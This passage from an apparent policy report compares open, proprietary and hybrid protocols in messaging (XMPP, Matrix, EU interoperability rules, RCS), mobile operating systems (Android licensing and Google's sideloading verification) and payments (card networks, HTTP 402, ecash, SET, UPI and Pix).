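WhatsApp had more than 3 billion monthly users by spring 2025, according to Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, owns it. Tencent reported about 1.4 billion in 2025 for WeChat and its Chinese version, Weixin. Apple does not publish a figure for iMessage. No federated messaging network comes close to any of them in number of users.

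### Can a federated protocol keep up?

Moxie Marlinspike, who then led Signal, argued in *Reflections: The ecosystem is moving* (2016) that nobody could build a competitive federated messenger any more. Part of his argument is about speed, but the more interesting part is about XMPP's extensions, which are of little use unless everyone adopts them. If Ben's program doesn't support video, Ana can't video call him even if hers does, and she may not know why. Marlinspike thought this uncertainty was often worse for consumers than not having the feature at all.

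Suppose a message has to pass through two programs and two servers, and a new feature works only if all four support it. If each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it, the feature works for only $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent, of pairs of users. A company that controls all four can bring the figure close to 100 per cent with one update.

Marlinspike also doubted that federation gives users much control. People tend to gather at one large provider, as email users have at Gmail, and their main protection is the threat of leaving. Users of closed services could already make that threat, because phone numbers let them find the same friends on another app. Marlinspike pointed out that market leaders in messaging had come and gone. This point has held up less well than the rest of the argument, because WhatsApp was the largest messaging app in 2016 and still is.

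In *Re: The ecosystem is moving* (2016), a reply posted to an IETF mailing list, the XMPP developer Dave Cridland wrote that Marlinspike had some valid points but had drawn "very self-serving" conclusions. Daniel Gultsch, who writes the XMPP app Conversations, gave a fuller answer in *An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'*. Gultsch says that XMPP did gain extensions for mobile networks, but that many programs lacked them because their developers were volunteers working in their spare time. Conversations did better because he could work on it full time. He also cites the web, where HTML changed enormously on top of a stable HTTP, and where Internet Explorer once held well over 90 per cent of the market and then lost it.

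Gultsch is probably right that the immediate cause is a shortage of paid developers, but federation may cause that shortage. A company that pays to improve an open network shares the benefit with every other operator, while WhatsApp's owner keeps the benefit of improving WhatsApp. Browsers avoided this problem because large companies had their own reasons to pay for them. A website can also offer a new feature to visitors with up-to-date browsers without waiting for other websites, whereas a messaging feature has to work in both the sender's and the recipient's software.

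Matrix, which launched in 2014, is the most prominent newer attempt at a federated messenger. Each conversation is a room, and every server with a member in the room keeps a copy of its history, so no single server controls it. Gateways called bridges connect rooms to networks such as Slack and IRC. The French civil service and the German armed forces have built their own messaging systems on Matrix.

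Matrix's developers conceded several points to Marlinspike. They estimated in 2020 that they had taken about six times as long to match the features of a centralised system they had built earlier, and that about 35 per cent of active users on the visible network were on a single server. They were still finishing encryption by default, almost four years after WhatsApp. But they said they could by then release features as fast as centralised services, and that the freedom to choose a server, a country and an app was worth the extra work. They also disputed that changing apps is easy, since a person who leaves has to persuade all their friends to install something new.

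### Connection by law in Europe

The European Union tried to connect messaging services by law instead of waiting for an open protocol to win. Article 7 of its Digital Markets Act requires a "gatekeeper", a company large enough to have special duties under the act, to connect its messaging service with any provider that asks, free of charge. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Meta a gatekeeper for WhatsApp and Messenger. In February 2024 it decided not to designate Apple for iMessage.

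The Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets three deadlines for WhatsApp to work with other messaging services: 7 March 2024 for messages and files between two people, 7 September 2025 for group chats, and 7 September 2027 for voice and video calls. Meta must publish its technical terms and fulfil a reasonable request within three months. However, each provider must first sign an agreement with Meta, and its app connects to WhatsApp's servers on WhatsApp's terms (Meta, 2024). The Digital Markets Act therefore gives competitors the right to connect to a proprietary network but does not make its protocol open.

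The first connections arrived in November 2025, twenty months after the first deadline. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named two small partners, BirdyChat and Haiket. The Commission lists both as having launched that month, but Meta's compliance report of March 2026 described Haiket as still in advanced testing. Group chats with another app became possible only in December 2026. *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026) reports that BirdyChat, by then renamed Balsio, was the only partner to support them. Meta had built its side in time for the 2025 deadline, so the delay was at least partly due to a lack of partners ready to use it.

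The Commission says it monitors how many people use the connection, but it has published no figures. The nearest substitute is BirdyChat's waiting list, which PPC Land put at 50,000, though people on the list may not have sent a message. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) nevertheless counts messaging among the act's early benefits, because a small European company had entered the market. The review did not change Article 7 or extend it to social media. Tech Policy Press reported that the extension had attracted little support in the consultation.

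Uptake is low partly because WhatsApp users have to switch on third-party chats. In the earlier example of networks with 70 and 30 users, if one in ten users of the large network opts in, each user of the small one gains 7 contacts instead of 70.

The competitors with the most users also don't want to connect to WhatsApp. Signal and the Swiss app Threema both declined in 2024 on privacy grounds. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts that small firms will favour compatibility, but it leaves out multi-homing, the use of several services at once. Most people with Signal can also install WhatsApp, so a link would give Signal few new contacts, and it would weaken the privacy that attracts its users.

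The owner of a proprietary network can also withdraw access it has granted. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to shut out rival AI assistants, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore the assistants' access within five working days.

### RCS between iPhone and Android

Rich Communication Services (RCS) is the phone industry's replacement for SMS. It adds large photos, typing indicators and proper group chats. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, publishes the specification, but an independent developer can't simply set up an RCS server and join. Messages travel through the mobile operators, many of which use servers run by Google.

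Apple resisted supporting RCS for years. In a 2013 email later disclosed in court, its software chief, Craig Federighi, warned colleagues that an Android version of iMessage would make it easier for parents with iPhones to buy their children Android phones. In November 2023, while the European Commission was still considering whether to designate iMessage under the Digital Markets Act, Apple announced that it would support RCS. It added support in 2024 but kept iMessage for conversations between iPhones.

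RCS is improving slowly. End-to-end encryption between iPhones and Android phones began in May 2026 and works only if the operator supports it (Klosowski, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, 2026). WhatsApp had finished encrypting its whole network ten years earlier. Replies to a particular RCS message were due on iPhones only with iOS 27 in September 2026 (van Genabith, *Dank RCS*, 2026). That month Google announced that RCS between the two kinds of phone had reached three Japanese operators (ケータイ Watch, *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内*, 2026). The delays support Marlinspike's point about coordination. But the default messaging apps on almost all smartphones can now use a shared specification, which XMPP never achieved. Where RCS has replaced SMS, the outcome is a hybrid, because the specification is open but operators, Google and Apple control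 access.

### The seven conditions

XMPP had much in common with email, including free code, similar addresses and servers that anyone could run. The clearest difference is that commercial mail services connected before any of them dominated, whereas AOL already had nearly the whole messaging market when Jabber appeared. Users also expected more new features from chat than from email, especially once they had smartphones.

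| Condition | XMPP against AIM, MSN and Yahoo | XMPP and Matrix against phone apps |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | For an organisation's internal chat; little for a person whose friends used AIM | The same; bridges help where the other network permits them |
| Free working code | Yes, from 1999 | Yes, and WhatsApp built on it |
| Largest firm's interest in connecting | Against: AOL had more than half of the users | Against: Meta connects in Europe because the law requires it |
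| Control of identity and contacts | Each service controlled its names; an XMPP address depended on its server | Users keep phone numbers and address books, which helped closed apps to grow |
| Need for central handling of abuse | Moderate: Google restricted outside invitations because of spam | Higher, with billions of reachable phone numbers |
| Public money or mandate | A condition on AOL's video features, which never forced a connection | European law since 2024, with small partners only; some governments use Matrix |
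| Pace of change | Moderate | Fast, which favoured firms that controlled both ends |

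## Mobile operating systems

Nearly all smartphones run either Apple's iOS or Google's Android. Apple keeps iOS for its own iPhones, while manufacturers from Samsung to Xiaomi build on Android. Android is a hybrid of open and proprietary, because Google gives away the code but decides which manufacturers may include its app store. It runs on about seven in ten phones, so people who say that openness wins like to cite it.

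Mobile operating systems belong in the sample even though they aren't protocols, which govern messages between separate systems. Their application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands an app uses to make the phone do something, are another kind of standard. Android and iPhone apps use different commands to take a photograph, for example, so an app written for one system won't run on the other. Developers therefore have to choose which APIs to write for, much as companies once chose between network protocols. The network effect is indirect, because users attract developers, whose apps attract more users.

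Readers who find the comparison with mobile operating systems too loose can leave it out. Of the five remaining contests, open protocols won two (computer networks and email), proprietary ones won two (messaging on computers and on phones), and one ended in a hybrid (RCS). With mobile operating systems included, open protocols won two of six.

### From Symbian to Android

When Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, Nokia's phones ran Symbian, which had more than 60 per cent of the smartphone market. Many companies gave their staff BlackBerrys for email, and Microsoft charged manufacturers a fee for Windows Mobile. Google, which had bought Android's original developer in 2005, announced Android in November 2007 together with the Open Handset Alliance, a group of manufacturers, mobile carriers and others. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008.

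Manufacturers such as Samsung and HTC needed an operating system that could compete with the iPhone's, but Apple did not license iOS to them. Android was free and came with Google's apps. According to the research firm Gartner, Android's share of smartphone sales rose from 4 per cent in 2009 to 72 per cent in the third quarter of 2012, while Symbian's fell from 47 per cent to under 3 per cent.

Free code alone can't explain Android's success. Nokia released Symbian's code as open source in February 2010, when Symbian still had a larger installed base than Android. A year later, Nokia chose Microsoft's new Windows Phone for its smartphones.

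Android had 68.5 per cent of the world's mobile web traffic from January to September 2026 and iOS had 31.3 per cent, according to StatCounter figures reported by MobiLoud (2026). Android's lead in sales is wider. In the second quarter it had 73 per cent of sales, against 20 per cent for iOS and 5 per cent for Huawei's HarmonyOS, according to NoypiGeeks. In the United States, iOS had 51 per cent of sales that quarter, down from 69 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and Android had 49 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research.

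### Free code, licensed apps

Google publishes Android's source code through the Android Open Source Project, and anyone may change it and sell the result, called a fork, without paying. The free code covers a phone's basic functions but not the Play Store, Gmail, YouTube or Google Play Services, a package that supplies apps with functions such as notifications and maps. If a taxi app uses Google's map to show where the car is, its developer has to rewrite that part before it will work on a fork.

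Manufacturers that wanted Google's apps had to accept a series of contracts, which Wolters Kluwer's *AG Opinion in Google Android* describes. A manufacturer first had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. It could then sign the distribution agreement, which gave it the Play Store on condition that it also installed Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. A manufacturer that had signed both could get a share of Google's advertising revenue if it kept rival search services off an agreed range of devices.

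Google defended the first agreement on technical grounds. The Android Developers Blog (2011) said that manufacturers were free to customise Android, but that nobody could expect apps to run flawlessly across incompatible devices. Incompatibility was a real risk, as OSI products had shown. But Google could have dealt with it by testing only the phones that carried its apps, whereas the agreement covered everything a manufacturer sold.

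The Taiwanese company Acer planned to launch a phone with Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba, at a news conference in Shanghai on 13 September 2012, but cancelled the event at short notice. *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure*, published by Alibaba's Alizila, said that Google had threatened to cancel Acer's licence to use Android on its other phones. About 90 per cent of Acer's phones ran Android, so launching this one model would have put most of its phone business at risk.

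Google replied that members of the Open Handset Alliance, which Acer had joined in 2009, had promised not to ship incompatible versions of Android. They could still take part in competing ecosystems. MarTech's *Google* noted that Acer could therefore sell phones with Microsoft's proprietary system but not with an incompatible one derived from Android's open code.

Google and Alibaba disagreed about whether Aliyun was a version of Android. Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, said that Aliyun contained Android's runtime, the part that runs apps. Alibaba's spokesman, John Spelich, said that the two systems only shared a Linux base and that Aliyun happened to run some Android apps. He asked for someone to make Google define Android. No standards body could settle the question, and Google's contracts let Google decide it.

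MarTech also doubted that Google could have threatened to withdraw a licence, since nobody needs one to use open-source code. Alibaba may have meant the licence for Google's apps. The European Commission later found that Google had made this licence conditional on the anti-fragmentation terms since at least January 2011.

### The European case

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the Commission about Google in March 2013. On 18 July 2018 the Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. It objected to all three kinds of agreement and concluded that Google had used them to protect its income from search advertising. Google's hold over manufacturers came from the Play Store. The Commission found the store dominant among Android app stores everywhere except China, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's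 *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026).

In October 2018, Google began letting manufacturers that used its apps also sell devices running Android forks in Europe, but charged them for the main set of apps. It licensed Search and Chrome separately for free and did not require manufacturers to put them in any particular place on the phone, according to *Appendix C Google's OEM Agreements* from the CMA, Britain's competition authority.

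In September 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the part of the decision about revenue sharing and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026. According to the summary of the ruling in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), the judges accepted that people tend to stay with the apps that come with a phone, and that Google had not shown that its quality or users' preferences alone explained this behaviour. They also upheld the finding that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to restrict the market for incompatible versions of Android. The final ruling came almost fourteen years after Acer cancelled its launch, too late to help Aliyun.

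### More open systems and their missing apps

Three systems were meant to be more open than Android. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched phones with Firefox OS in 2013 and gave up on them at the end of 2015. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, tried to raise $32 million for a phone in 2013 and received pledges of about $13 million. Its Ubuntu Touch system first appeared on a phone in 2015. Canonical stopped work on the system in 2017, but volunteers still maintain it. The Linux Foundation hosted the third system, Tizen, and Samsung, the world's largest phone manufacturer, sold Tizen phones from 2015 to 2017.

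All three had too few apps. Suppose adapting an app to a new system costs €50,000, one in ten phone owners installs it, and each installation earns €1. The developer breaks even when the system has 500,000 phones. But people won't buy a phone that lacks their bank's app, so the system may never reach that number. Most developers could afford to write for both iOS and Android, a form of multi-homing, but a third version would have cost about as much as either of the first two and reached far fewer people.

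Mozilla hoped to avoid the problem by using web pages as apps, since millions of them already existed. But WhatsApp never released an official version for Firefox OS. KaiOS, which was derived from Firefox OS, did much better on cheap phones with keypads, and WhatsApp released a version for it in 2018. Low prices and support from Jio, a large Indian phone company, also helped, so WhatsApp alone doesn't explain KaiOS's success.

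Windows Phone also failed, even though it was proprietary and Microsoft was neither poor nor disorganised. This suggests that the three didn't fail simply because their backers were weak. Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, said in 2017 that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but that Windows Phone had too few users for most companies to bother. Tizen still runs on Samsung's televisions, whose owners need only a few video apps.

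A fork of Android had a better chance of overcoming the shortage of apps, because it could run many existing Android apps with little extra work. But Google's contracts kept established manufacturers from selling forks. Amazon didn't depend on Google's apps, so it was free to use a fork for its Kindle Fire tablets, and it ran its own app store.

The closest thing to an experiment came in May 2019, when American trade restrictions cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps but left it able to use the free Android code. Its sales fell outside China but rose that year inside China, where phones did not carry the Play Store anyway. Restrictions on chips make the comparison less clear from 2020 onwards, but the first year suggests that outside China the licensed apps mattered more to buyers than the open code. Huawei has since moved to its own system, HarmonyOS, whose share of Chinese phone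 sales rose from 17 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

### Private development and developer verification

Google has always decided which changes go into Android, but until 2025 it developed some parts, such as the Bluetooth software, in public. At the end of March that year it moved all the work to internal branches that only companies with a licence for its apps can see. Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025) reports that Google said keeping public and private versions synchronised wasted engineers' time. Most people who build on Android start from finished releases and would notice little, but outsiders who want to contribute now work with code that is weeks or months old.

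In January 2026 Google also cut its Android source code releases from four a year to two, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). It still publishes security fixes every month. Anyone may still use the code, but Google's licensed partners see it before potential rivals do.

The most heated dispute is about installing apps from outside the Play Store, known as sideloading. Google wants developers to prove their identity and register their apps with it, even if they never use its store. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It began with Google Play and the app stores of six manufacturers, including Samsung and Xiaomi.

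From January 2027, Google will extend its developer verification rule to every country and, over several months, to every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). The rule applies only to certified devices, in practice phones with Google's apps, so people who install an Android fork without those apps are not affected.

About forty organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project and F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, had asked Google in February 2026 to withdraw the plan. In a letter that Nextcloud (2026) published in full, they objected that developers who don't use Google's store would need Google's permission to reach users. Google could then disable any app on any certified phone, and would hold a list of the world's Android developers, including some whose work puts them at risk from their own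 governments. They also said that Google had given no evidence that Android's existing protections, such as warnings and malware scans, were inadequate.

Google answered that scammers stay on the phone with victims and talk them through switching off those protections. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes a way for experienced users to get around the rule. They turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and identify themselves again. After that they can install unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Students and hobbyists can share apps with currently up to 50 devices without paying or showing official identification.

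This weakens some of the critics' claims. Keep Android Open's campaign page *Your phone is about to stop being yours* says there is no opt-out, which is wrong if the one-day procedure works as Google describes. Registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of installations. But Google's evidence is weak too. Forsythe cites an estimate that scams cost consumers $442 billion in a year, but that figure covers all scams and doesn't show how much of the loss came from unregistered apps.

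The critics' strongest point is Google's conflict of interest. Mehta (2026) reports in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown* that the developers of NewPipe, an app for watching YouTube without advertisements, have refused to register. Google owns YouTube and sells those advertisements, so even if it never abuses the rule, it will decide how hard it is to install an app that costs it money.

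### Why Android is a hybrid

Android fits the hybrid category better than the open or proprietary one. The code that prevailed is open, and Amazon and several Chinese companies have used it without Google's apps. But most people outside China use a version that depends on licensed software, and Google controls changes to the code, most of the defaults and access to the main app store.

Apple has even more control. It let iPhone owners install apps only from its own store until European law forced it to allow other stores in the EU in 2024. Regulators can loosen either company's control one function at a time. In 2026, for example, the European Commission opened eleven Android features to rival AI assistants, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90 dominant Google to share its search data* (2026).

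### The seven conditions

Firefox OS, Ubuntu Touch and Tizen entered the market after the competition had begun, so they don't count as three more losses. They are still worth comparing with Android because their code was also free.

| Condition | Android against Symbian, BlackBerry, Windows and iOS | Firefox OS, Ubuntu Touch and Tizen against Android and iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | Yes: a manufacturer got a free system with Google's apps | Little: buyers lost apps they already used |
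| Free working code | Yes, from 2008 | Yes, but Android had it too |
| Largest firm's interest in connecting | Against: no leading firm wanted its apps to run on rivals' systems, though all phones could call one another | Against: Google kept its store and apps for approved versions of Android |
| Control of identity and contacts | Users kept their phone numbers but lost the apps they had bought | The same, with more purchases to lose |
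| Need for central handling of abuse | Moderate: app stores screened for malware | High, which favoured firms that could pay for screening |
| Public money or mandate | Neither mattered much; European action came after Android had won | Little |
| Pace of change | Fast, and Google could pay for it | Fast, which was hard on small teams |

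## Payment networks

Visa and Mastercard connect thousands of competing banks, so a shop can accept a card without having an account at the bank that issued it. The card networks admit only members, unlike the internet, which also joins separately owned networks but is open to anyone. Since 1994, engineers and companies have proposed several other ways to pay on the web, but none displaced cards. India and Brazil have built systems that now handle more payments than cards do there, but each has a central operator and strong government backing.

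### How a card payment works

Most card payments involve four parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, the merchant, and the acquiring bank that handles the merchant's card payments. The network connects the two banks and sets the rules between them. Suppose Ana buys a coat for $100:

1. The shop's terminal sends her card details and the amount to the acquiring bank.
2. The acquiring bank passes the request to the network, which uses the first digits of the card number to find the issuing bank.
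3. The issuing bank checks that Ana has enough credit and that the purchase doesn't look fraudulent. Its answer travels back along the same route within seconds.
4. A day or two later, the issuing bank pays the acquiring bank, keeping back a share called the interchange fee.
5. The acquiring bank pays the shop, minus the shop's full fee, and the issuing bank bills Ana for $100.

If the shop pays a 2 per cent fee, it receives $98. Of the other $2, the issuing bank might keep $1.60, the acquiring bank 25 cents and the network 15 cents. Real splits vary by country and card type. European Union law, for example, limits interchange on consumer credit cards to 0.3 per cent, or 30 cents on Ana's coat.

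Every payment system has to attract both shops and cardholders, and each group has little reason to join without the other. Interchange, the issuing bank's large share of the fee that shops pay, helps solve this problem by giving banks a reason to issue cards. Banks often pass part of it on to cardholders as rewards. Shops bear the cost, but they accept this once enough of their customers carry the card.

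The network's rules also determine who loses money when a thief uses a card. American law limits a credit cardholder's loss to $50. If the thief uses a stolen chip card in a shop, the issuing bank usually bears the rest. Online, where the shop sees only a card number, the bank can usually take the payment back, so the shop loses both the money and the goods. In a book chapter on online card payments, Gordon Agnew wrote that some merchants with large profit margins could tolerate this risk, but many found it unacceptable.

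### From BankAmericard to Visa

Bank of America had to attract both cardholders and shops when it launched its BankAmericard in Fresno, California, in September 1958. It mailed unsolicited cards to about 60,000 residents so that it could promise local shops plenty of customers. More than a fifth of the accounts fell behind on payments, and the bank lost millions of dollars, more than a small bank could have afforded, before the card became profitable.

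American law prevented Bank of America from opening branches in other states, so in 1966 it began licensing its credit card to banks there. The licensees had to exchange paper sales slips with one another, and they argued over delays and over who owed what. They also disliked promoting a competitor's brand. In 1970 Bank of America gave up control to a new company owned by the member banks and led by Dee Hock, a manager at a licensee in Seattle. The company renamed the card Visa in 1976.

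Another group of banks had founded the Interbank Card Association in 1966. Its card was called Master Charge and later MasterCard. Member banks owned both networks until Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa did so in 2008.

Bank of America let banks in other states join its card programme, although the programme was the largest and Katz and Shapiro's model suggests the bank would therefore resist sharing it. The bank gave up little, because it could not serve customers in those states anyway, and connecting to banks there made its Californian cards more useful.

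When banks owned Visa, it was a little like a standards body, since competitors met to agree on shared rules. But only financial institutions that met its conditions could join, and the members used the rules against outsiders. Until American courts ended the practice in 2004, Visa and Mastercard barred their American members from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

The card networks are proprietary, even though their messages largely follow ISO 8583, an international standard that anyone can buy. A programmer can use the standard to write software that produces a correct payment request, but can't send the request into Visa's network without a member bank's help. The networks were proprietary when their member banks owned them, and they still are now that shareholders do. This report therefore doesn't count the rivalry between Visa and Mastercard as a contest between open and proprietary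 protocols. The relevant contest is between cards and open ways to pay on the web.

### The unused status code

The web's designers expected payment to be part of its basic protocol, HTTP. When a browser requests a page, the server's reply includes a three-digit code, such as 404 for a page it can't find. The designers reserved 402 for "Payment Required".

In *Re: http hooks for payment for services?*, a message to a web developers' mailing list, Raggett (1994) explained how the HTTP status code 402 was meant to work. The server would send 402 with a list of acceptable ways to pay, and the browser would repeat its request with a line called ChargeTo. Raggett added that the scheme still needed a suitable method of authorisation, but the designers never agreed on one.

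Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had "scribbled down" HTTP status code 402 ("Payment Required") because he wanted the web to carry both paid and free content, according to Carvalho (2015), who had asked him about it. Carvalho had built websites that used 402 and found that browsers had no set way to respond to it, a gap that Raggett had left.

A draft submitted to the IETF (2017) proposed putting standard payment requests into HTTP 402 replies, but it expired the following year. According to Mozilla's *402 Payment Required*, browsers still treat the code as a generic error. A newspaper that adopted 402 on its own would therefore have turned readers away without collecting payment. Developers have recently revived the code for payments by software, both in x402, a protocol for AI agents, and in the IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026).

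### Electronic cash

Several companies tried to make small payments possible on the web without waiting for its designers to do so. Cards work badly for small payments because part of the fee is often fixed. If a shop pays 30 cents plus 2 per cent on each sale, the fee for selling a 10-cent article is more than the article's price.

The most inventive of these systems was ecash, from DigiCash, a company founded by the cryptographer David Chaum. It let people spend electronic coins without their bank learning where. In simplified form, Ana's computer chose a serial number $x$ for a coin and disguised it with a random number $r$ before sending it to the bank. The bank took a dollar from her account and signed the disguised number with its secret key $d$, whose public counterpart is $e$:

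$$(x\,r^{e})^{d} = x^{d}\,r \pmod n$$

Ana's computer divided the result by $r$, which left $x^d$, the bank's signature on a number the bank had never seen. When a shop deposited the coin, the bank could verify its own signature and check that nobody had spent $x$ before, but it couldn't link the coin to Ana.

Mark Twain Bank in St Louis began the first trial of ecash in 1995. After three years about 5,000 customers had accounts, with an average of $20 in each. Buyers had to install software and open an account before they could spend ecash, and few places accepted it. The bank told Computerworld (1998) that people had been afraid to use credit cards online in 1995 but no longer seemed to be, which weakened one of ecash's selling points. DigiCash remained hopeful, pointing out that cash machines had taken nearly 20 years to catch on, but it filed for bankruptcy in November 1998.

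DigiCash held patents on ecash and licensed it to banks, so its failure was not a loss for open protocols. CyberCash and First Virtual, rivals that also failed, were private companies with their own systems too. These failures show that a payment system offers little to its first users, however clever its design.

### SET against the web form

The card networks made the most expensive attempt themselves. Visa and Mastercard had been developing competing designs for online card payments, but in 1996 they combined them into Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), with help from IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others. InformIT's *Introduction to Secure Electronic Transaction (SET)* describes it as an open specification.

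SET addressed a weakness in payments over Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the Netscape protocol that web shops already used to encrypt traffic between a browser and a server. SSL hides Ana's card number on its way to the shop, but the shop can read and store it, and a thief who breaks into the shop's server can steal it. The shop also can't tell whether the person typing the number is Ana.

With SET, Ana would have a program called a wallet, which held her card details and a digital certificate proving her identity. The wallet encrypted the payment details so that the shop couldn't read them. It also computed a hash, or short fingerprint, of the payment details and another of the order, joined the two and signed a hash of the result:

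$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(H(\text{payment}) \,\|\, H(\text{order}))\big)$$

The shop received the order and the hash of the payment details, while the bank's side received the payment details and the hash of the order. Both could check that Ana had approved this payment for this order, without the shop seeing her card number or the bank learning what she had bought.

Everyone involved needed new software and certificates to use SET, and the early products worked badly together. *On your mark, get SET, wait!* (Roberts, 1998) described a trial in which Chase Manhattan gave 25 employees wallet software for shopping at Wal-Mart. The bank found that products could comply with SET and still fail to communicate, as OSI products had. A purchase could take up to 90 seconds. If it failed, the fault might lie in the wallet, the shop's software, the bank's gateway or the customer's modem,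 and Chase had no way of dealing with the resulting phone calls.

Wal-Mart's Robert Davis told Roberts that consumers would have to get wallets before merchants would offer SET. Chase's Leslie Wollin hoped that a couple of banks and a couple of merchants would draw in others. Visa and Mastercard planned to charge shops lower fees for using SET, but a shop would get the lower fee only on sales to customers who had wallets. Suppose a shop made 10,000 online sales a year at $50 each, and SET cut its fee by half a percentage point, or 25 cents a sale. If 2 per cent of its customers had wallets, it would save $50 a year, far less than the cost of installing the software.

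SSL required much less of shops and customers. A shop needed a certificate for its own server, but customers already had browsers and cards, so the first shop to install SSL could sell to all of them that day. By the spring of 1998, according to Roberts, a handful of retailers had completed hundreds of thousands of SSL purchases, perhaps millions, without a major breach. One executive called SET "a giant waste of time", even though the executive's company publicly supported it.

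SET never came into wide use. Its successor, 3-D Secure, sends shoppers to their own bank to confirm a purchase and doesn't require a wallet. Shops that use it can generally pass the cost of fraud to the bank that issued the card, so each shop has a reason to adopt it even before others do.

SET and SSL both had public specifications, so the contest between them can't show the effect of openness. SSL won because it was simpler, even though it was weaker, which is good evidence that benefits to lone adopters matter. With either protocol, the payment ended up in Visa's or Mastercard's network. Online payment therefore counts as a proprietary win, though over weak opposition. The only open alternative to the networks themselves was an HTTP status code with no working payment method behind it.

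### UPI and Pix

India and Brazil avoided the problem of early adoption by organising the banks centrally. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) launched in April 2016 and is run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned company that the central bank helped to set up. Brazil's central bank launched Pix on 16 November 2020 and runs it directly.

Ravi pays a tea seller in Mumbai by scanning a QR code with a UPI app. The app sends the payment request through a partner bank to NPCI, which runs UPI. NPCI finds the seller's bank, instructs Ravi's bank to debit his account and the seller's bank to credit the seller's, and sends confirmation to both sides within seconds. Ravi and the seller can use different banks and apps. Pix works in much the same way, with Brazil's central bank keeping the directory of users and moving the money between banks.

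Brazil required every bank and payment company with more than 500,000 active customer accounts to offer Pix and made it free for individuals, so most Brazilians with bank accounts could use it from the start. The banks had to give their customers a working service, whereas GOSIP, the American purchasing rule for OSI, had let agencies buy products and leave them unused.

India relied more on persuading banks, 21 of which took part at the start, and put more pressure on businesses. In 2020 it banned fees on merchants' UPI payments and required businesses with annual sales above 500 million rupees to accept them. UPI also benefited by chance in November 2016, when the government abruptly cancelled most of the country's banknotes and people had to look for other ways to pay.

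Both systems are now very large. UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of the year, it handled 86.7 per cent of India's non-cash payments by number but only 9.6 per cent by value, according to central bank figures reported in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). The average UPI payment is 1,297 rupees, and businesses and banks use other systems for large transfers.

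Pix has 154 million users and carried 80 billion payments worth more than 35 trillion reais in 2025 (Cecchin 2026, *Pix faz 6 anos com 154 milhões de usuários e 1 bilhão*). It set a daily record of 319.7 million transactions on 6 November 2026 (Máximo 2026, *Pix bate recorde e supera 319 milhões de transações em um dia*). It now accounts for more than half of Brazil's payments (Dourado 2026, *Pix faz 6 anos e já responde por mais da metade*).

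### Two apps and a cap

Although every UPI app can reach every UPI user, two apps start most of the payments. PhonePe started 45.1 per cent of them in October 2026 and Google Pay started 31.9 per cent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share was 77 per cent, down from 85.1 per cent two years earlier.

NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of payments. An app above the limit would have to stop accepting new customers, though existing customers could keep using it. NPCI gave the large apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline twice, to the end of 2026. On 30 November, Business Standard reported that NPCI was likely to extend the deadline again, probably for a shorter time, but had not decided.

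PhonePe argues that its size does no harm. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, told Business Standard that 600 million Indians had yet to join UPI and that nothing stopped other companies from recruiting them. His colleague Rahul Chari said that the apps were completely interchangeable. They have a point, because people who leave PhonePe can still pay everyone they could pay before, whereas AOL's customers lost their contacts when they left. But if PhonePe's app failed, nearly half of UPI's traffic would have to move to other apps, and many people might not have a second one ready.

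The delay over the cap is connected to a dispute about fees. UPI apps have earned little from payments since the ban on merchant fees, so small companies struggle to pay for advertising and new features. Parliament made fees possible in August 2026, according to Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026). NPCI then planned to charge merchants 0.4 per cent on most purchases above 2,000 rupees from 15 October, but postponed the charge until after Diwali, according to The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026). The charge had still not taken effect at the end of November.

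On a purchase of 10,000 rupees, the merchant would pay a fee of 40 rupees. The customer's bank would get 16, the payment gateways 12, the app 8 and the app's partner bank 4. A 2 per cent card fee would cost the merchant 200. Supporters expect the income to help small apps grow, but apps would earn it in proportion to their traffic. If purchases make up the same share of each app's traffic, PhonePe would collect about 45 per cent of the apps' income from the fee, so the fee could help PhonePe more than its smaller rivals. The two largest apps have already lost market share without the fee or an enforced cap.

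### Do UPI and Pix count as open wins?

These networks are arguably open because they connect competitors. A small bank's customers can pay a large bank's customers on the same terms, and users can switch apps and still pay the same people. Brazil's central bank calls Pix digital public infrastructure, according to Máximo. For most people, these connections may matter more than who writes the specification.

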